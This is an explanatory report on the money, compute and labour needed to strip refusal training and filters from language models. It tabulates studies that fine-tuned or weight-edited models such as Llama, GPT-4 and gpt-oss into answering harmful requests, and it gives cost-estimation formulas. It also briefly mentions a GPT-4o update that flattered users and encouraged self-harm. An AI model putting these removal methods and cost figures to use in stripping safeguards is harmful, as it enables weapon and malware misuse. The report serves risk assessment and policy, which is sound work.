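# What it costs to remove the safeguards from an AI model

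## Safeguards, open weights and what it means to remove a safeguard

A safeguard is anything built into an AI model or placed around it to stop harmful use. Companies that build large models train chatbots to refuse requests for malware or for help with a weapon, and they run software that screens questions and answers. Some also leave dangerous material out of the training data. People who can alter a model can often undo these safeguards, and researchers have been measuring what it takes to do so since at least 2023.

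Removing a safeguard takes money, computing time, example data and skill. How much it takes depends on the size of the model, which safeguard someone wants to remove, and how much of the model they can access. A figure quoted without those conditions can be very misleading. Deleting a filter from a program on one's own computer and teaching a model virology it never learned both count as "removing a safeguard", but the work involved is almost entirely different.

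### Weights, and the ways people change them

A language model or an image generator is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by adjusting them repeatedly on examples. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two models has 116.8 billion parameters (here, another word for weights) in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models open source, but most developers who publish weights do not release the training data and training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

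A model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, when it learns patterns from an enormous body of text or images. In refusal training, which comes later, developers use demonstrations and people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to decline harmful requests. By then the model already has much of the knowledge that the refusals are meant to withhold. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a 2023 test in which researchers trained two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, on just ten harmful examples. Both models then answered a wide range of harmful requests that the examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that they had taught the models nothing new and had only uncovered existing behaviour.

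They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Most fine-tuning is innocent, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking. Low-rank fine-tuning is a cheaper version that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, a set of extra numbers that shifts the model's behaviour when the two run together. Training the add-on takes less memory and time than training the whole model, and the result is a small file that is easy to pass on.

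A weight edit requires no further training. Someone finds the pattern in the model's internal computation associated with refusing, then changes the weights directly to suppress it. Practitioners often call this abliteration.

The cost of computing depends on the number of GPU-hours it takes. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip developers use to train most AI models; ten processors running for six minutes also make one GPU-hour. OpenAI reports that the original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. GPU memory is the memory on the processor itself. It limits how large a model the processor can hold, and therefore whether a person can do the work on the machine they have. The 120b model fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes because OpenAI stored most of its weights in compressed form, at a little over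 four bits each. At the more usual sixteen bits, the same weights would fill about 234 gigabytes. Training generally takes more memory than running a model because the processor must keep track of the adjustments as well as the weights.

### Three kinds of safeguard

A learned refusal is part of the weights, so every copy of the model includes it, and removing it means changing the weights. The model keeps the knowledge it had refused to share. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI staff trained a version with the refusals removed. It refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, and they found that such training could leave scores on general benchmarks intact. Stanford HAI reports that training on popular, entirely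 harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful examples did, so a business that only wants a more useful assistant may weaken the safeguards by accident.

A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request before the model receives it, or the answer before the user does, and blocks whatever it classes as harmful. On a company's own servers this can be a serious obstacle, since the company decides when the filter runs, can log what it catches, and can close the account of a customer who keeps setting it off. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filter out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes filters released alongside open weights as trivial to disable, though still useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated users. This is one reason OpenAI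 warns that businesses running gpt-oss themselves may have to add protections that its own service would have supplied.

If a developer keeps a dangerous subject out of the training data (data filtering), the model has little knowledge of that subject to withhold, so an attacker has to add it. The attacker must find the material, know enough to tell good from bad, and then either train the model on it or supply it as text each time. Removing knowledge after training is much less dependable. "Unlearning" trains a model to lose a subject it has already learned, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that the technique has tended to obscure the knowledge without deleting it. Recovering an unlearned subject is therefore likely to take an attacker about as much effort as removing a refusal, and much less than teaching the model a subject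 that was never in its training data. Concept erasure, which alters an image generator so that it no longer produces a given subject or style, raises the same doubt.

### Three kinds of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts models into seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public. Three distinctions matter most for removing safeguards.

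A person with only chat access to a model sends it text or images through a website, an app or a programming interface and gets a reply. They cannot change the model, so they can only look for a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak evades a safeguard without removing it. The safeguard still applies to the next user, and once the company notices the trick, it can train the model against it.

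A paid fine-tuning service sits in between. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy without seeing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model offered this way. The 2023 test of GPT-3.5 Turbo used such a service, and the training cost less than $0.20. The researchers also got past the safeguards with examples that were not openly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag, so screening the uploads would not have been enough.

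Stanford HAI concluded from this that the safeguards of closed models are as easy and affordable to get round as those of open ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) disagrees, arguing that removal is far cheaper when the weights are public. Stanford HAI's conclusion rests on one closed model as its provider sold it in 2023, and providers can change what their services accept. Even if the training fee is tiny, the altered copy may not last, because it stays on the company's servers, where the company can inspect it and shut it down.

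Downloadable weights give a person everything. They can fine-tune or edit the model as often as they like, test the result in private and share it, and nobody else needs to know. Safeguard and access together settle what work the attacker faces:

| | Chat alone | Paid fine-tuning service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned refusal | Find wording that evades it, and find more when the company fixes the gap | Get training examples past the provider's checks | Fine-tune the model or edit its weights |
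| Filter beside the model | Evade it in each conversation | Evade it, where the provider still runs it | Leave it out |
| Knowledge never trained in | Supply the material as text | Train it in, past the provider's checks | Train it in, or supply it as text |

Weights can also get out without the developer releasing them. A thief who copied a closed model would have as much control over it as someone who downloads an open one, and the model would be more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of this kind up to December 2025.

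### Why a developer cannot take weights back

Once someone has copied the weights to their own computer, they can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer cannot see who uses the model, switch it off, or change it. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants the old model's weaknesses has good reason not to.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare this case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could not withdraw that model in the same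 way. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere.

The safeguards in a released model stay as they were on the day of release, while tools for removing them improve and computing gets cheaper, so the cost of removal is more likely to fall after release than to rise. Removal also needs to be done only once. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so the first removal has a fixed cost and each later user pays almost nothing.

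### Who needs the figure, and for what decision

Developers ask what it costs to remove a model's safeguards before they release it, because that is their last chance to act on the answer. If removal is cheap, they have to judge the model by what it can do without its safeguards. If it is expensive, the safeguards may offer some protection, at least against people who cannot pay. Tse and colleagues, in a framework written jointly for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, allow full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and the "uncensored" versions that others may make from it. Otherwise, they suggest slower routes to release. Z.AI took one with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights last.

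With gpt-oss, OpenAI instead assumed that someone would remove the refusals and asked how dangerous the resulting model could be. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI says that its internal safety group reviewed the tests and found the model still below the company's "High" capability level, at which, in biology, a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. These results contributed to the decision to publish the model. This reasoning depends on the model's limited capabilities and hardly at all on the strength of its refusals, so it would not apply to a model that reached the threshold.

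Evaluators outside the companies, some of them in government, also ask this question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must examine the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Institute treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare before the skills of today's closed models may become available without the same safeguards. Safeguards on open models matter more as the gap shrinks, but they had little effect in these tests. One of the two models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused some tasks, but the evaluators got past the refusals by retrying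 a few times.

Governments have to decide whether to restrict open weights, and if so which. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and it advised the government to build the capacity to monitor the models and to act if their capabilities grew. Stanford HAI urged lawmakers to worry less about the distinction between open and closed models, arguing that a closed model with a fine-tuning service carries much of the same risk.

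## Deciding what to count in a removal cost

Researchers have reported costs of under $0.20, under $2.50, under $200 and under $245 for roughly the same task, fine-tuning a chatbot until it stops refusing harmful requests. The models differ in size, but much of the difference in cost comes from which expenses the researchers counted.

The lowest figure comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. It covers only OpenAI's training fee. They took their ten examples from an existing collection and did not count the time they spent checking that each one was harmful. The test's conditions no longer hold, but *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) still gives the figure as the cost of compromising a strongly aligned model.

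Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, reported removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 70B (70 billion parameters) for under $2.50, the cost of 45 minutes on one rented processor. For the 8-billion-parameter version he also used a free online computing service, so that removal cost $0. He took his training examples from two earlier projects, including that of Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023). Their paper, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, had put the cost at under $200, including both the processor and the generation of synthetic examples. Volkov reused those examples without counting what they cost to make, so some of the apparent fall from $200 to $2.50 is a change in accounting. His method was also faster, but it is hard to tell how much each change contributed because Lermen and colleagues did not split their $200 between data and computing.

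Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, counted the most and got the highest figure. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of refusal training.)

| | Reported cost | Computing or training fee | Training examples | People's time | Testing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Under $0.20 | Yes | No, taken from an existing set | No | No |
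| Volkov | Under $2.50 | Yes | No, reused from earlier projects | No | No |
| Lermen and colleagues | Under $200 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | Under $245 | Yes, partly estimated | Yes | Only for preparing the examples | No |

### A formula for the whole cost

A fuller estimate would look like this:

**expected cost = (GPU-hours × rental price + data + labour hours × wage + checking) ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds**

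For Volkov's larger model, the first term is 0.75 GPU-hours at about $3.30 an hour. On a paid fine-tuning service, the provider's fee replaces this term. Data is the cost of buying, writing or generating the examples. Labour is the time someone spends choosing a method, running it and fixing problems. Checking means sending test requests to the altered model, reading the answers, and confirming that it can still do ordinary work.

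The division accounts for failed attempts. If half of attempts fail, a person needs two on average for each success, which doubles the cost.

As a hypothetical example, an attempt might require $3 of computing, $20 of data, ten hours of work at $30 an hour and $10 of checking. It would cost $333, or an average of $666 per success if half of attempts fail. Computing is less than 1% of the total, so even a 90% fall in processor prices would barely change it.

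The simple division overstates the cost for anyone who learns from a failure, because they can reuse the examples and most of what they learned on the second attempt. If the data and eight of the ten hours are one-off costs, the expected total in the same illustration drops from $666 to about $406. The wage is also debatable, since a company would pay a salary for those hours, while a hobbyist might count them as free.

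### The bill in Zhan and colleagues

Zhan and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, then estimated what it would cost someone to repeat the process with publicly available tools. They collected 598 harmful prompts and held back 59 for testing. They used another model, which already lacked refusals, to answer the remaining 539, and kept the 340 examples with harmful answers for training.

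| Item | How they priced it, in 2023 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompts | One hour of student work at $17 for 78 prompts, scaled up to the whole set | $135 |
| Generating the answers | Rented processor at $6.50 an hour | About $2 |
| Filtering the answers | Commercial labelling at $0.08 each | About $43 |
| Training GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI's fee | $2.10 |
| Or training GPT-4 | Estimated fee | $63.18 |

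They give the $135 and a total of $180 for the first three items; the two smaller amounts follow from their rates. The full cost is about $243 with GPT-4 (26% of it for training) and about $182 with GPT-3.5 Turbo (roughly 1% for training). Preparing the data, which was mostly human work, cost far more than computing.

OpenAI did not sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public at the time, so the researchers assumed it would cost thirty times as much as fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same ratio as the prices for using the two models. The paper gives the GPT-3.5 Turbo rate as $0.080 per thousand tokens (the word fragments that providers bill by), but its totals add up only if the rate is $0.008 and the service bills for the data three times.

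The $135 is also a notional price, because students wrote only 78 of the prompts and the other 520 came from an existing set that cost the researchers nothing. Without a charge for those 520, the GPT-4 bill falls to about $125, half of it for training. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, counted borrowed examples as free. At the student rate, writing ten prompts would cost about $2.20, more than ten times their training fee.

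In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues report that around 30 examples were also enough to remove GPT-4's protections. If every cost fell in proportion to the number of examples, the total would be about $24. But the model trained on the smaller set gave more answers that mixed harmful help with language discouraging the user, and the researchers also counted those as successes.

These are 2023 prices for a service that has since changed. After the researchers reported their findings, OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts out of customers' training data. The 340 examples still got through when the researchers tried again, but a provider can tighten its filters, which would raise the labour cost.

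### The first copy and the later ones

The formula gives the fixed cost of a first removal. Each later user pays the marginal cost. If one person spends $245 and 1,000 people use the result, the removal costs about 25 cents per user, plus the download. With 100,000 users, it costs about a quarter of a cent each.

The download can also be small, as with Volkov's add-on, which is less than 100 megabytes and works for anyone who already has the matching Llama model. He notes that someone published a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals after 20 days, so most people who wanted one never had to pay the fixed cost.

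The fine-tuned GPT-4 could not spread like this, because it stayed on OpenAI's servers. Each new user would have to go through the account that created it or pay for their own removal. The 25-cent calculation therefore applies only to models whose weights people can copy.

A misuser who is content with a published copy of an altered model faces the marginal cost, but one who has stolen unreleased weights, or who needs a model that nobody else has altered yet, faces the fixed cost.

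### When a safeguard counts as removed

The chance of success in the formula depends on what counts as success, which researchers do not agree on. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, found no common definition of a successful attack. Volkov counted eleven ways of calculating attack success rates, eight of them with their own sets of test requests.

Refusals are the easiest thing to count. Lermen and colleagues searched the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request" and found 5 refusals in 520 requests. They also had GPT-4 generate a second set of 783 requests from their own samples. The original model refused 744 of these and the altered one refused 5. For the altered model, they also had a person read every answer, and used whichever count was higher. That check matters because a phrase search misses refusals in unfamiliar words and counts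 nonsense replies as answers.

An attack success rate takes more work to measure, because it requires judging whether each answer is actually harmful. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. Llama-2-7b-Chat gave top-scoring harmful answers to 50% of test requests after training on ten examples, and to 80% after either fifty or a hundred. Removing the safeguard therefore takes ten examples if the threshold is a 50% success rate and fifty if it is 80%, while a hundred were not enough to reach 90%.

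The standard can also differ within a single test. In HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, an answer to most requests counts as a success if it attempts the harm, even if the malware it provides would not run. Answers to copyright requests count only if they reproduce the protected text. In Volkov's tests, fine-tuning raised the success rate of Llama 3 8B on chemical and biological requests from 4% to 96%, while the rate on copyright requests fell from 27% to 17%. A model may fail the copyright requests because it does not remember the text, even if it no longer refuses to recite it.

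Most researchers now use a judge, usually another language model, to label each answer harmful or harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open-weight models. On a balanced sample, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to requests that involved no attack.

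People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, they agreed with that judge in 1,437 cases, about 22% (the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped). The suggested correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its harmful verdicts that are right, so a reported 90% becomes 45% if the precision is one half. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

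The study covered jailbreaks and could not measure harmful answers that the judge missed, so the size of the error for fine-tuned models is unknown. Some jailbreaks produce garbled text that causes judging errors, and fine-tuning may do this less often. But the poor results on plain requests suggest that fluent answers are hard to judge too.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's mistakes affect the result:

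**measured rate = (share of harmful answers the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))**

In their example, two models both give harmful answers to half of all requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 60% for the first model because it wrongly flags more harmless answers than it misses harmful ones, and 46% for the second because it does the reverse. A judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones would report the 60%. If a removal mostly failed and the true rate was 10%, that same judge would report 36%.

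Retries have a similar effect. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a harmful request on each try, asking 392 times gives a 98% chance of at least one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that judged one jailbreak by the best of 392 answers and another by a single answer. They also put each of 160 requests to an unaltered Llama 2 model fifty times, and for 83% of the requests the judge accepted at least one answer as a success. Counted that way, the safeguard was mostly gone before anyone had spent anything on removing it, partly because the test set included mild requests, such as tips for using adult dating apps. Real misusers can also retry, so counting the best of many answers is reasonable as long as the result isn't compared with a single-answer rate.

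A model can try to comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even where the instructions would have failed. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) avoids this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and then measuring how much accuracy remains after an attack gets past the refusals. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), the loss of accuracy was close to zero for fine-tuning and over 90% for some attacks that keep rewording the request, and it shrinks as models become more capable. On this evidence, a high success rate from fine-tuning is more useful to a misuser than the same rate from rewording.

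Removal studies usually check separately whether the model keeps its general ability. Lermen and colleagues found almost no change in their largest Llama model on two standard tests. Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores changed by one to three points on most of five tests. Volkov described the loss in his models as minimal, yet the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B fell from 76% to 68% on school mathematics. He used a shortened test, so some of that drop may be noise. If a misuser needs the model to do mathematics, though, this removal only partly succeeded, and the full cost includes another attempt.

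### What the published figures leave out

Failed runs are the most obvious omission from removal costs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, five times for each combination of model and data, changing only the random starting point. In the most extreme case, the model from one run complied with 73% of unsafe requests and the model from another complied with 82%. If success required 80% compliance, the first run would fail and the second would succeed purely by chance. They note that most researchers run such experiments only once because of the expense, so most papers give no basis for estimating the chance of success.

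People also spend time finding settings that work. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for measuring what models can do once their safeguards are gone, includes an automatic search over training settings, because small differences can decide whether a supposedly tamper-resistant safeguard fails. Each trial uses computing time. For models built to resist removal, the result depends heavily on the attack budget, which is the number of steps and attempts an evaluator allows. The toolkit also includes 51 harmful training requests, each with a carefully prepared answer. Someone had to write or check those answers, but later users don't have to repeat that work.

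Published costs almost always leave out the researchers' own time. Zhan and colleagues priced the students' hour of prompt-writing but not the work of designing the method or judging the test answers, so their $245 is the cost of repeating a method they had already shown to work. Free help from others is also left out. Lermen and colleagues thank the Center for AI Safety for the use of its computing cluster, so the whole project probably used more computing than its $200 budget suggests. For the weight edit, Volkov measured performance on an altered model that another research group had sent him.

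These omissions make removal look cheaper than it was for the people who did it first. The low figures may be about right for someone who comes later and can use the published method and the examples already in circulation.

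## Compute and money needed, by size of language model

Removing the refusals from a language model of up to about 120 billion parameters costs between a few cents and a few tens of dollars in computing. Most of that range comes from differences in method and in the processors people rented, and less of it from the size of the model.

### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

The longest series of measurements involves Palisade Research, a group that studies how people could misuse AI systems. In the first paper, *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. According to Volkov, who wrote the third paper, the training took tens of GPU-hours and used about 18,000 low-quality question-and-answer pairs.

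Lermen and colleagues then removed the safeguards from the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat and from Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. They used one processor and a smaller set of about 5,000 better examples. They reported a single upper limit of $200 for all the models, which shows that an individual could afford to do this to a 70-billion-parameter model in 2023, but not how much more that model cost than the smallest one.

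In 2024, Volkov removed the safeguards from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for under $0.50, using one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Llama 3 70B took 45 minutes. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model. He describes these methods as three to five times faster, which matches the 8B result, but they were only 1.5 times as fast on the 70B model.

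More recent figures tend to come from people who needed an altered model for some other purpose and recorded what it took. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, has an appendix on the compute used to attack three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers attacked them either by training on example answers or by reinforcement learning, where a scoring program rates the model's own answers and training favours the ones that score well. Each attack took between 1.00 and 1.83 GPU-hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia processor. The appendix also lists five attacks from earlier papers, which took 0.38 to 1.08 GPU-hours.

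*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) proposes a defence that requires a deliberately harmful model as a reference. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,500 harmful examples took 62 seconds on four H200 GPUs, or about four GPU-minutes.

*Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, October 2026) reports the cost of removing refusals from two much larger models, which was a preliminary step in that work. Removing them from Google's Gemma 4 31B cost about $25, with $16 spent on examples and $9 on training. Removing them from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b cost about $9, with $5 spent on examples and $4 on training.

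| Study | Model and size | Processor | Time | Dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 13B | – | Tens of GPU-hours | Under $200 | Total budget |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B | One GPU | – | Under $200 | Examples and rental |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3 8B | One A100 | 5 minutes (later 1) | Under $0.50 | Rental |
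| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3 70B | One A100 | 45 minutes (later 30) | Under $2.50 | Rental |
| *Token Buncher*, 2025 | Qwen2.5 3B | H200 | 1.00 to 1.33 GPU-hours | – | Computing time |
| *Token Buncher*, 2025 | Qwen2.5 7B | H200 | 1.50 to 1.67 GPU-hours | – | Computing time |
| *Token Buncher*, 2025 | Ministral 8B | H200 | 1.83 GPU-hours | – | Computing time |
| *Defending Against Harmful Supervision*, 2026 | Qwen2.5 7B | Four H200s | 62 seconds | – | Training time |
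| Burzyński and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | – | – | About $25 | Examples and training |
| Burzyński and colleagues, 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | – | – | About $9 | Examples and training |

The table omits the cost of under $245 that Zhan and colleagues reported because OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4 and the cost depended on what OpenAI charged for its service.

The rows are hard to compare. A GPU-hour on one processor can do as much work as several on another. Volkov's training of Llama 3 8B took 30 minutes instead of five on a free service that used an older Nvidia chip, the T4. The models also come from different companies and years, and the studies stopped training at different points. Volkov was trying to find the fastest method, whereas the *Token Buncher* researchers wanted strong attacks to test a defence against and had no particular reason to make them fast.

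The last column is as important as the dollar figures. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of how such defences fail, gives no GPU-hour total because the recorded training times leave out some of the computing for generating answers, judging them and building the defences. The experiment included 96 attacks and tested the models at 2,016 points along the way, with 1,000 harmful requests each time, which produced about two million answers to judge. A misuser who wants one working model needs only a tiny fraction of this checking, but for a researcher it can easily take more computing than the training.

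### Why a larger model costs little more

A larger model does more arithmetic for every word it processes, but three things keep the cost of removing its safeguards low.

Removing safeguards takes few examples, and Qi and colleagues needed as few as ten. There is little sign that bigger models need more. Volkov drew on the same datasets for his 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. Teaching a model to follow instructions takes far more examples. The three projects listed in the *Token Buncher* appendix used between 940,000 and 5 million. Removal probably needs so few because it only uncovers behaviour that the model already has.

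The second is that the person removing the refusals can choose to train very few parameters. *Mostly Reading* (2026), a study of ordinary fine-tuning, describes low-rank add-ons for Llama 3.1 8B that were each trained on a single processor. Each add-on has 20,971,520 trainable parameters, about 0.26% of the model's 8 billion. Training so few parameters saves a lot of memory. Volkov notes that training all of Meta's first 65-billion-parameter Llama takes more than 780 gigabytes, or about 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate, training all of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 96 gigabytes, while training the add-on would take only about a quarter of a gigabyte beyond the space for the frozen model.

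Low-rank fine-tuning reduces memory use more than training time, because every example still passes through the entire model and it usually takes more steps to get the same effect. In the *Token Buncher* appendix, the earlier attacks that used low-rank fine-tuning took 0.38 to 0.43 GPU-hours, and those that trained every weight took 0.67 to 1.08. The processors differed, so the exact time saving is uncertain, but it is far smaller than the several-hundredfold reduction in trainable parameters.

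The third is compression, which works here because the original weights stay frozen. At sixteen bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes. Lermen and colleagues say it needs 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory at eight bits and at least 35 at four. This is why a model that size could be altered on a single processor, although training it would normally take a machine full of them.

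Among small models, training time rises much less than model size. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes 108 add-ons trained for a purpose unrelated to refusals, which took an average of 3.12 hours for a 3-billion-parameter model, 3.76 for one with 7 billion and 3.36 for one with 8 billion. *Token Buncher* shows a steeper rise. Its 8-billion-parameter model was 167% larger than its 3-billion one, and took 38% longer to train with reinforcement learning and 83% longer with example answers. Some of the work, such as loading the model and preparing the text, doesn't grow with the model, and it makes up a larger share of a short job.

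Over a wider range, the time grows roughly in proportion to model size. Volkov's 70-billion-parameter model is 8.75 times the size of his smaller one and took nine times as long. At $2 an hour, that raises the rental from about 17 cents to $1.50. Examples, labour and checking came to $330 in the previous section's hypothetical attempt, so moving from the small model to the large one would raise the total cost by less than half a percent.

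### A rule for estimating the computing

Training time depends on how much text the model processes and how fast the processor gets through it, and the speed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the model. Volkov uses a figure of 380 tokens per second on one processor for the first 65-billion-parameter Llama. At that speed, a million tokens take about 44 minutes, or 0.73 GPU-hours. Dividing by 65 gives a rule of thumb:

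**GPU-hours ≈ 0.011 × billions of parameters × millions of tokens of training text**

Volkov's own removals took 0.0104 GPU-hours per billion parameters for the smaller model and 0.0107 for the larger. Both figures match the rule if he trained on about a million tokens (5,000 examples of around 150 words each). He does not give the length of his examples, and his software was probably faster than the 380-token figure assumes, so the close agreement is partly luck. The four GPU-minutes in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision* work out at 0.0098 GPU-hours per billion parameters, but on a faster processor.

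In the *Token Buncher* attacks, the 8-billion-parameter model took 1.83 GPU-hours, or about 0.23 per billion parameters, more than twenty times Volkov's rate. The attacks trained all of the weights instead of a small add-on, and reinforcement learning also takes time to generate and score answers. It seems reasonable to treat 0.01 and 0.23 GPU-hours per billion parameters as the low and high ends of what a removal might take.

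The other half of the estimate is the rental price, which varies more than people tend to assume. Four papers from September and October 2026, none of them about removing safeguards, give a sense of the range:

| Source | Processor | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | RTX 4090 | About $0.81 |
| *From a Prompt to Repertoires* | Not tied to one model | $2.00 |
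| *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence* | A100 | About $2.74 |
| *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* | B200 | About $14.21 |

The lowest price is about $0.81 per GPU-hour, from *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), where 109 GPU-hours cost $88.60 including setup and downloads. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for an 8-billion-parameter model but not for a 70-billion-parameter one, even at four bits per parameter. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) uses a flat rate of $2.00 per GPU-hour. The highest price, from *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), is for one of the fastest processors available. It would finish the same job sooner, so the difference in cost per job is smaller than the difference in hourly price.

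The A100 price applies only if the customer uses the entire machine. Amazon rents these processors in groups of eight for $21.958 an hour. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence* estimates that the 108 add-ons cost $1,012 with all eight processors busy and $8,093 with only one working at a time. Someone who rented the machine for a 45-minute removal and used only one processor would pay about $16.50 instead of $2.06.

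For Gemma 4 31B, for example, the low rate gives about 0.3 GPU-hours and the high rate about 7, or $0.60 to $14 at $2.00 per GPU-hour. Burzyński and colleagues reported spending $9 on training, which falls inside that range and was not used to set either end of it.

Trial runs would raise the estimate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used 109 GPU-hours, of which 45 went to training runs for the main experiment and the rest to pilots, follow-ups and other work. If removing safeguards took the same proportion of extra computing, the computing would cost between $1.50 and $34. Adding $16 for examples brings the total to between $17 and $50, excluding labor. Ten hours of work at $30 an hour would cost $300, at least six times that total.

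The rule works less well for gpt-oss-120b. It gives a training cost of $2.30 to $54, and the reported figure of $4 is close to the bottom of that range. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 5 billion out of 117 billion. Counting only those 5 billion would give $0.10 to $2.30, which is too low. For models of this kind, the total number of parameters determines how much memory is needed, while the time depends more on the number in use, so a person estimating the cost should probably calculate both ranges and expect the answer to lie between them or a little above the smaller one.

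This also explains how a model almost four times the size of Gemma could be cheaper to train, but it may not explain why the examples for the larger model cost $5 instead of $16. Costs for only two models are not enough to show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the way the researchers prepared the data.

### How removal compares with building a model

Pre-training a model takes about a million times as much compute as removing its safeguards. Volkov estimates that pre-training the first 65-billion-parameter Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens took more than 116 GPU-years, or about a million GPU-hours. Removing the refusals from a slightly larger Llama took him 0.75 GPU-hours. Both figures are for similar work on models of similar size, so the gap comes almost entirely from the amount of text, which was over a trillion tokens for pre-training and perhaps a million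 for removing the refusals.

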